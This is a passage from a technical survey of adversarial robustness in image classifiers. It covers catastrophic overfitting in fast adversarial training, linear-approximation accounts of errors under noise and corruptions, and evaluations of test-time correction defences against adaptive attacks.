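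They proposed instead that a random start shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With the recommended settings at 8/255, the average perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When training was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with that smaller step reached 45.4 percent robust accuracy, and FGSM with a random start reached 45.6 percent. This explanation is also incomplete, because a later method, N-FGSM, avoids the collapse by adding stronger noise, even though its perturbations are larger.

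Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a shallow network, with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, so a slight change to the image switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no comparable filters in deep networks.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

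GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to FGSM training:

λ × E[1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))],

where η is a random point in the permitted ball and E[ ] is the average. The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts, averaged over five training runs that continued to the end.

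| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with gradient-norm penalty | 77.5% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 13.6% |
| FGSM with CURE penalty | 80.2% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 25.4% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
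| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

AutoAttack reduced the GradAlign results to 44.5 percent at 8/255 and 20.6 percent at 16/255. It reduced the random-start result at 8/255 by a similar amount, to 42.8 percent, so masking does not explain GradAlign's advantage there.

GradAlign made training about three times slower than FGSM alone, because it differentiates a function of the gradient. It also did not help on ImageNet at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, where plain FGSM training did not collapse. Robust accuracy there stayed the same or fell slightly. FGSM with a random start did collapse at 6/255, contrary to the pattern on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs.

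Rocamora and colleagues (2024) avoid the slow second differentiation in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*. Their method, ELLE, penalises the measure of nonlinearity that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used to compare trained networks,

[L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b)]²,

where a and b are random points in the ball and c = (1 − t)a + tb lies between them. Because the penalty contains only values of the loss, each update needs the loss at three extra points but no gradient with respect to the input.

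*SORA* (2026) describes several families of remedies, including adding noise and adapting the step size during training. Some methods combine approaches; *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), for example, penalises the linearization error and scales the attack step.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign and found that aligning the scores instead of the gradients gave better results in half the training time. They could also drop the alignment term if they kept the random noise on the images. Training on noisy images may itself keep the loss smoother, so this doesn't necessarily mean that alignment is irrelevant.

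### Why does the loss stop being linear?

GradAlign's success shows that keeping the loss nearly linear can prevent the collapse, but not why the loss becomes nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the training data.

They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and varied its strength β, the amount by which it changes each pixel. They then trained networks with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse. The result depended on how β compared with ε:

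- If β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and training went as usual.
- If β was much larger than ε, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification.
- If β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the last case, the pattern identifies the class on clean images, but an attacker can largely erase it, so a robust network has to combine it with the content of the original image. PGD-trained networks did this, while networks with ordinary training used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to rely on the pattern alone.

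Curvature rose early in both PGD and FGSM training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept growing under FGSM until it was about 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that combining the two kinds of information requires a more nonlinear network. The extra nonlinearity makes FGSM ineffective as a training attack, so the network can go back to using the easy pattern.

To test this, they removed from each original image the part that overlapped with the added patterns, so that the network no longer needed to combine the two. Curvature stayed low and no setting caused a collapse. Filtering fine detail out of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images also prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising the robust accuracy of FGSM training from zero to 47.0 percent. The same filter did not prevent it at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the only cause.

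In this account, lost linearity is an intermediate cause of the collapse. The data lead the network to learn a more curved loss, and the curvature disables the attack used in training. This explains why GradAlign can stop the collapse without changing the data, and why GradAlign and N-FGSM needed stronger settings as the added pattern became more useful. Both methods lowered curvature when they worked, which supports the idea that noise helps partly by keeping the loss smooth.

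The evidence is strongest for the artificial patterns. On unmodified CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed the same rise in curvature but could not identify the features responsible. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

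*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. For a plain FGSM step, the linear approximation always predicts a rise, so a fall means the linearization error is larger than the predicted rise. Penalising these examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation, which suggests that small failures of linearity precede it.

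Two other papers examine what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This resembles the loss of harder features in the experiments with added patterns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a specific trigger. The FGSM perturbation would be the trigger, which fits the jump in accuracy under FGSM. Both descriptions are compatible with a loss that bends, since a network that responds differently to FGSM points than to the points around them cannot be linear across the ball.

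### Linear but steep

The collapse concerns whether a one-step attack remains useful for training. GradAlign allows a fairly clean test of a separate question, whether linearity makes a network robust without any attack in training, because its penalty depends only on the direction of the gradient. The penalty is zero for any two-class linear classifier, however steep, because the gradients are perfectly aligned. This includes the fragile linear margin 100x − 49.

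When Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined GradAlign with ordinary training instead of FGSM training, robustness did not improve significantly. Aligned gradients made the FGSM examples reliable, but the network still had to train on those examples to become robust.

CURE produces robustness without adversarial examples, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust. However, their experiment does not isolate curvature, because halving every gradient of the loss cuts the CURE penalty to a quarter without changing how much the gradient's direction varies. The method of Qin and colleagues does not isolate curvature either, because its penalty on E(x) also discourages steep margins and its other term penalises the gradient directly.

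Small gradients are not enough for one-step training either. At a perturbation size of 16/255, FGSM training with a gradient-norm penalty varied widely between runs and gave less than half the robust accuracy of GradAlign.

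## Does the linear approximation predict errors under noise and natural corruptions?

The linear approximation mostly predicts errors under Gaussian noise. In several image classifiers, the fraction of noisy copies of an image that the network misclassifies is close to what a flat decision boundary would produce. Errors under fog, blur and contrast changes are harder to predict because these corruptions move an image far in a non-random direction. The gradient still helps explain which of them harm a given model, but there are clear exceptions.

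### What noise does to the margin

Suppose noise δ adds an independent Gaussian value with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every input. Write g for the gradient of the margin at x and H for its Hessian. To second order,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first-order term g·δ averages to zero because each entry of δ is as likely to be positive as negative. Its variance is σ²‖g‖₂², so the gradient's norm determines how much the margin varies.

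The average itself moves only because of curvature. The product δᵢδⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ and to σ² when they are equal, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute. Their sum is the trace of H, and the average change in the margin is

½σ² tr(H).

In a ReLU network, the bends at region boundaries take the place of the Hessian. In the one-input example, adding noise with σ = 0.5 at x = 0.5 lowers the average of score (a) from 1.5 to 1.33, because both of its bends point down. Score (c) has a downward bend at 0 and an equal upward bend at 1. Both are 0.5 away from the input, so their effects cancel and the average stays at 1.5.

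### The error rate of a linear classifier

If the margin is linear, it has a Gaussian distribution under noise, with mean m(x) and standard deviation σ‖g‖₂. The classifier makes an error when the margin falls below zero, which happens with probability

Φ(−m(x)/(σ‖g‖₂)) = Φ(−d/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, and d is the distance to the decision boundary. In the linear case, d equals the first-order distance estimate.

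If the margin is 1.25 and the gradient has length 5, the distance to the boundary is d = 0.25. With σ = 0.1, the boundary is 2.5 standard deviations away and the error rate is Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6 percent. For an image with 3,072 inputs, a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, about 22 times the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Yet more than 99 percent of such vectors leave the answer unchanged, because only the component of the noise along the gradient matters, and its typical size is 0.1 regardless of the number of inputs.

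The formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the decision boundary from the error rate under noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a linear model misclassifies 1 percent of noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1, its decision boundary must be 0.23 from that input. Even an error rate that looks harmless therefore implies that a very small adversarial perturbation exists.

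Slight curvature can make this prediction badly wrong for noise while hardly affecting an attack. If the margin in the example has a curvature of −0.05 in every direction, an attack step of length 0.25 lowers it by an extra 0.0016, which is negligible next to the 1.25 from the gradient. Under noise, the effect depends on the trace of the Hessian, which is 3,072 × (−0.05) ≈ −154. The average margin therefore falls by 0.77, and the error rate rises from 0.6 to about 17 percent. The linear formula is accurate for noise only if the curvature, averaged over all input directions, is very close to zero.

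### How flat real decision boundaries are

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested how flat decision boundaries are by combining random noise with adversarial attack. They chose a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and searched it for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. A random subspace captures about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, so for a linear classifier this perturbation should be about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. The factor is about √d for a single random direction and 10 for a subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions. A perturbation 10 times as long may still be too small for a person to notice.

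They prove that the same law holds for a nonlinear classifier, up to constant factors, if its decision boundaries are flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. The condition is demanding, since for a single random direction among 3,072, the radius must be more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. In the example with a curvature of −0.05, the radius is only about 400 times that distance.

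The table gives the measured length of the smallest perturbation in the subspace, divided by the length of the smallest unrestricted perturbation and then by the predicted factor √(d/m). A value of 1 matches the prediction exactly. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over 1,000 images.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
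| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The fit is very good, but even the smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions on MNIST, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on ImageNet. The search could choose the worst perturbation within each subspace, so these results don't show what happens under pure noise.

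Ford and colleagues used pure noise. For each test image, they found the σ at which a network misclassified 1 percent of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. They plotted the median for each group of 50 images, and most medians lay close to the line expected for a flat boundary. This was true for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with either ordinary training or training on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the line, and its boundary was farther from the images than its errors in noise implied.

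The agreement is looser for single images. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of one panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and a targeted attack found an error at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error of another class at 0.024. The noise error rate for one wrong class can therefore poorly predict the distance to the nearest boundary.

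These experiments test whether the boundary is flat, which is a weaker property than a linear margin. Both compare noise with a distance to the boundary found by searching, not with the first-order estimate from the gradient at the clean image. The boundary, where the margin reaches zero, can be perfectly flat even if the margin drops steeply at first and then levels off. The results are therefore consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the gradient changes greatly along an attack step.

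### Noisy images are close to errors

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any classifier. Let μ < 1/2 be the error rate on noisy copies of an image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance that the linear formula gives for the clean image. A classifier with a flat boundary reaches this maximum. If the error rate is 1 percent at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

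The five models tested came close to the maximum, so their errors were arranged almost as favourably as possible. Such a model has to make fewer errors to move them farther from the noisy images. At σ = 0.6, the median distance can exceed 5 only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵.

The link between noise and attacks also provides a check for gradient masking, because a defence that moves a flat boundary away from the data should improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had shown to rely on masking, and none improved accuracy in this noise.

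A network can fail this check and still resist small attacks. An adversarially trained MNIST network was more robust to small l∞ perturbations than an ordinary one, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes and magnifies those that cross the threshold, so the network is far from linear.

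### Shrinking the Jacobian

If the gradient controls the spread of the scores under noise, training a network to have a smaller Jacobian should reduce its errors. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, tested this by adding a multiple of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm to the training loss. Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, so they estimated it by projecting the scores onto a random unit vector, computing the gradient of the projection, and multiplying the gradient's squared length by the number of classes. The estimate is correct on average, and one random vector per image was enough. On MNIST, training took about 1.3 times as much computation as usual.

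The penalty cut the average norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 and left test accuracy at about 99 percent. Under white noise, the penalised network was more accurate than networks trained with weight decay or dropout. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the norm of a small convolutional network from 115 to 4.0 and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 percentage points. It again improved robustness to noise.

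On ImageNet, the penalty made a ResNet-18 more robust to attacks but had no visible effect on its robustness to white noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest this is because the network already handled noise well. They trained only one network at each penalty strength and call the results preliminary, but the result does not fit the linear formula, in which a larger distance to the boundary lowers the error rate at every noise level. Curvature could explain the mismatch, because penalizing the gradient at the clean image does not necessarily reduce the average drop in the margin under noise.

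### Corruptions other than noise

The standard test for natural corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
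- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide the total by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). CIFAR-10-C applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10.

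A network can achieve a better mCE by making fewer errors on clean images, even if corruptions raise its error rate just as much. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet, but its error rate on clean images is also much lower, at 23.9 percent against 43.5. After subtracting each network's clean error, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Comparisons of gradients with corruption accuracy across models therefore have to account for clean error.

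File format also affects measured accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images at the highest level of Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57 percent when they added the noise in memory and 10 percent on the published files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the images.

### A long step in a particular direction

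For a corruption that changes x by δ, the linear approximation still predicts a change of g·δ in the margin. But fog and contrast affect all images similarly, so g·δ need not average to zero.

Such a step can be large, as when an image's contrast is halved. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.25, the image is 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9 away from a uniform grey. Halving the contrast moves it 6.9 towards that grey, which is 28 times the distance to the boundary in the earlier example. A linear classifier would make an error if the cosine between this step and the downhill direction were more than 0.036. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 in magnitude, so a step that points even weakly downhill can cause an error.

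The gradient also changes greatly over a 3 percent FGSM step, and a step of 6.9 is about four times as long, so g·δ is unlikely to predict the size of the change in the margin accurately. It could still indicate which kinds of corruption are likely to cause errors. A direct test would compare g·δ with the actual change in the margin for each corrupted image. Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from comparing whole models by which frequencies they are sensitive to.

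### Splitting the gradient into frequencies

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) prove in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the input gradient is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, if the transform preserves lengths. The predicted change g·δ is therefore the sum, over all frequencies, of the gradient's component times the corruption's component. A corruption does the most damage when it is strong at frequencies where the gradient is large.

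Noise can be stronger at some frequencies than at others. If its standard deviation at frequency k is σₖ and the gradient's component there is gₖ, the variance of the linear prediction is the sum of σₖ²|gₖ|² over all frequencies. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the relation between noise and boundary distance to correlated noise of this kind.

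Training on noisy images can reduce errors under noise but increase them under fog. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.75, and the gradient has a low-frequency part of length 1 and a high-frequency part of length 5. Noise with σ = 0.1 then gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1 + 25) ≈ 0.51, which produces an error rate of 7 percent. Fog that moves the image 0.5 directly opposite to the low-frequency part lowers the margin to 0.25, so the image is still classified correctly. If training on noisy images changes the two lengths to 2 and 1, the standard deviation under noise falls to 0.22 and the error rate to 0.04 percent, but the same fog lowers the margin to −0.25 and the image is misclassified.

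Ford and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
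| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The adversarially trained network does worse in fog partly because it is less accurate on clean images. It was 8 points behind the ordinary network in the lightest fog and 32 points behind in the heaviest, so most of the larger gap must come from the fog itself.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained these results by measuring sensitivity at each frequency. They added a wave of l2 norm 4 to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate, then repeated this for every frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noise made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. Fog and contrast mainly change low frequencies. Noise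 changes all frequencies equally, but natural images are mostly low-frequency, so noise is high-frequency by comparison.

Two further experiments supported this explanation. When Yin and colleagues restricted noise to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. When they filtered high frequencies out of a network's input, it became more accurate on noise and blur but less accurate on fog and contrast.

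Gradients at clean images show a similar pattern. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, found that the loss gradients of ordinary networks are strong at high frequencies, while those of PGD-trained networks are concentrated at the lowest. Yin and colleagues added waves whose norm was far larger than the typical distance to a decision boundary, so the gradient at a clean image seems to give some information about the effect of large changes, at least for comparing models.

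### Changing the gradient's frequencies directly

Adversarial training and noise change many things about a network at once. Chan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the gradient's frequencies with a training penalty that shifts the loss gradient towards low frequencies. The penalty depends on the balance between frequencies, not on the gradient's overall size. They added it to both ordinary and FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

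| Accuracy on | Ordinary | Ordinary + penalty | FGSM | FGSM + penalty | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.1% | 93.1% | 84.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 54.3% | 69.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Frosted glass blur | 50.2% | 55.1% | 70.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Fog | 86.2% | 86.6% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 73.5% | 44.1% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| PGD attack | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

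Chan and colleagues conclude that increasing robustness to high-frequency corruptions reduces robustness to low-frequency ones. The results with FGSM training fit this conclusion, but the last row suggests a different cause. The plain FGSM networks had almost no accuracy under PGD, a characteristic sign of catastrophic overfitting, and the penalty largely prevented it. The penalised networks resembled PGD-trained ones in every row, so their lower accuracy on fog may come from successful adversarial training rather than from the frequency shift itself.

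The comparison is clearer under ordinary training, because the penalty did not change clean accuracy. It raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 5.6 points, as the linear account predicts, but did little harm at low frequencies. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on contrast, did not change significantly on fog, and rose by 3.6 points on frost, which also consists mainly of low frequencies. The penalised network did better on 14 of the 19 corruptions. A stronger penalty concentrated the gradient further and made overall performance worse.

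Krishnamachari and colleagues similarly penalize the share of the gradient's power in chosen frequency bands. They report that this can improve accuracy on images whose frequencies differ from those in the training data. Their measure is also a share, so two networks can have the same frequency profile even if one has a gradient ten times as large. Predicting errors from the linear approximation would require the frequency profile, the size of the gradient and the margin.

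### Training on noise that resembles fog

A network's robustness to fog depends on more than fog's frequency spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise that matched the typical strength of fog at every frequency. This made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1 to 90.9 percent at the lowest severity and from 74.3 to 46.3 percent at the highest.

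One reason suggested by the linear approximation is that the spectrum determines the variance of g·δ only when the waves have random signs. Fog brightens an image and reduces its contrast in a consistent way, so its waves combine in a fixed pattern, and g·δ depends on that pattern. Fog also hides part of the image, so the gradient at the clean image may not describe how the network responds to what remains.

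The trade-off between noise and fog can be avoided. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations. It improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, including low-frequency ones, and had the best overall result of the six training methods they compared.

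## Can a gradient step return a perturbed input to the right answer?

A gradient step can often correct an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary, provided the defender knows the right class. In practice the defender doesn't, so several methods use a substitute for the label. Most of their reported gains disappeared when other researchers attacked the correction and the network together.

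### The length of the step back

Suppose an attack has moved an image to x′, where the margin is negative. According to the linear approximation, the shortest correction that brings it back to zero has length

|m(x′)| / ‖∇m(x′)‖,

which is the first-order distance estimate measured from the wrong side of the boundary. If the gradient has length 5, an image with a margin of −0.1 needs an l2 step of 0.02, and one with a margin of −2 needs a step of 0.4. Images just past the boundary should therefore be easy to correct, and confidently misclassified ones hard.

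If the network classified the original image correctly, the correction never has to be longer than the attack, because undoing the attack restores the original. DeepFool stops about 2 percent past the boundary, so if the boundary is flat, the correction only has to be about 2 percent as long as the attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed and can end much farther from the boundary.

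As Armenta's failed attempts with a single region's linear map suggest, a correction should recompute the gradient as it goes.

### Why random noise can undo an attack

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied corrections that use no gradient. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with PGD and the CW attack, tuning both attacks to keep the images close to the originals, and accuracy fell to zero. Adding noise to the attacked images, or compressing them, raised accuracy to about 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and 70 percent on ImageNet, compared with 93.6 and 76.1 percent on clean images. The size of the change made by the noise or compression mattered much more than its type.

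The farther the attack moved an image, the harder it was to correct, as the linear approximation predicts. When Dziedzic and Krishnan added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to an attacked ImageNet picture, the prediction went from the adversarial class to the original class and then to unrelated classes. The range of noise levels that gave the original class was wide for the weakest attack, shrank as the attack grew stronger, and eventually vanished.

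However, the success rate is too high for a linear model to explain. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so if the class scores were linear around x′, noise would move the image away from the right class as often as towards it. An image with a negative margin would then return to the right class less than half the time, whatever the noise level. A rate of 85 percent implies that the scores curve in favour of the right class, and that the wrong answer is confined to a region that is narrow in many directions.

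The curvature measurements are consistent with this. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the eigenvalues of the Hessian were on average about ten times as large at adversarial examples as at the original images. Large eigenvalues alone don't show whether noise raises or lowers the margin on average, since that depends on the trace. A pocket of this kind also doesn't contradict the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues measured. They added noise to clean images, which can miss a small pocket that an attack finds.

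Dziedzic and Krishnan computed the loss gradient at each image, using each class in turn as the label. The predicted class had the smallest gradient for 99 percent of clean images but only 1 percent of adversarial examples from a CW attack that aimed only to change the prediction. This difference probably also reflects closeness to the decision boundary. The model had low confidence in its predictions on these adversarial examples, which keeps the loss gradient large.

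An attacker can easily defeat a noise defence by pushing the image farther past the boundary, often without making the perturbation visible. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that were designed to withstand Laplace noise also reduced accuracy to 24 percent when the defender used Gaussian noise and to 3 percent when the defender compressed the image.

### Using the model's own prediction

To compute the margin's gradient, a defender has to know which class is correct. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, use the network's own prediction instead. Their "anti-adversary layer" processes every image before classification:

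1. Record the class that the network predicts for the incoming image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with that class as the label, and move every pixel by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat step 2 once from the new point, then classify the result.

The two steps can change a pixel by 0.3, almost ten times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

The layer raised the accuracy of five robust CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack by about 19 percentage points on average. The best network's accuracy rose from 60.5 to 79.2 percent. On CIFAR-100, the average gain was about 11 points. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

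But the layer can't correct an image that the network already misclassifies, because it increases the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose the margin is linear and the two steps move it 5 further from zero. An image with a margin of 0.1 ends at 5.1, and one with a margin of −0.1 ends at −5.1, so neither answer changes. However, with the two-class loss used earlier, the loss gradient that an attacker sees at the first image becomes about 78 times smaller, which is an example of gradient masking.

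Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the original network also fools the network with the layer. They regard an attacker who knows about the layer as the least realistic case, and argue that protection against less informed attackers is still valuable.

### Using the structure of the image

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, look for a signal that doesn't depend on the label. They train a small additional network on clean images to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of one image, and different outputs for different images. The contrastive loss measures how badly the network does this. Attacks on the classifier tend to raise this loss, even though the attacker didn't target it.

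The correction adds random noise to the image, then takes 40 gradient steps that lower the contrastive loss while keeping the image within twice the attack's permitted distance. The original classifier then labels the result.

For this to work, lowering the contrastive loss has to raise the margin. If the angle between the correction and the margin's gradient is θ, the linear approximation requires a step of length

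|m(x′)| / (‖∇m(x′)‖₂ cos θ).

If the angle θ between the correction and the margin's gradient had a cosine of 0.1, an image that needs a step of 0.02 along the gradient would need a step of 0.2. If the cosine were negative, the correction would push the image farther into the wrong class.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on networks that already had adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of one such network on each dataset, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on the first three and 4/255 on ImageNet. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

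| Dataset | Attack | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 27.6% | 33.2% |
| SVHN | AutoAttack | 53.6% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet | CW | 27.8% | 30.9% |

Corrections that returned an image to its original class did not restore its original internal representation. In the last hidden layer, these corrected images were only about 10 percent closer to their clean versions than the attacked images were. This fits the first-order condition, which requires only that the correction cross the boundary.

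Mao and colleagues also tried an attack that raised the classification loss while keeping the contrastive loss low. This attack reduced the benefit of the correction but was less effective at fooling the classifier. They concluded that an attacker would do best to ignore the defence.

### What happened under stronger attacks

A correction followed by a classifier is also a classifier, with its own decision boundary. An attacker can search for images that are still misclassified after the correction, so the correction makes the system more robust only if this new boundary lies farther from the data than the original classifier's boundary.

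*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each input, using attacks adapted to each defence. None significantly improved on a good network without such a defence, and four made the underlying network less robust. The table shows six defences that modify the image, all tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

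| What guides the correction | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Same network without correction | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| A detector of attacked images | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Agreement between altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
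| A generative model of images | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The anti-adversary layer, in the first row, gave no benefit against an attack that uses only the predicted class, not its confidence. One would expect this if the layer's reported gain came from masking. Perturbations computed on the original network lowered accuracy further, to 63.7 percent with or without the layer.

For the contrastive method, Croce, Gowal and colleagues found that part of the reported gain arose because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. Mao and colleagues had attacked the network alone and then applied the correction, so many of the images they counted as attacked were clean. This explains why accuracy was higher under AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, than under CW. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead attacked the whole system, averaging over its random choices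 and computing gradients as if the correction returned its input unchanged. They used batches of 50 images instead of 512, which could have weakened the defence, but they reproduced the reported accuracy when they used the original type of attack.

The third method in the table relies on the instability of adversarial examples. It raises the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that misclassified images have steeper gradients, so the network's confidence in their current class will fall first. This corrected some images when the attacker ignored the defence. But an attacker who accounts for the defence can look for adversarial examples that are stable enough to survive it.

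The last two rows show that correction can help a network with no robustness of its own. The generative model raised the network's accuracy from zero to 33.7 percent, but adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy with no extra computation at test time.

### Inferring the original class from the error

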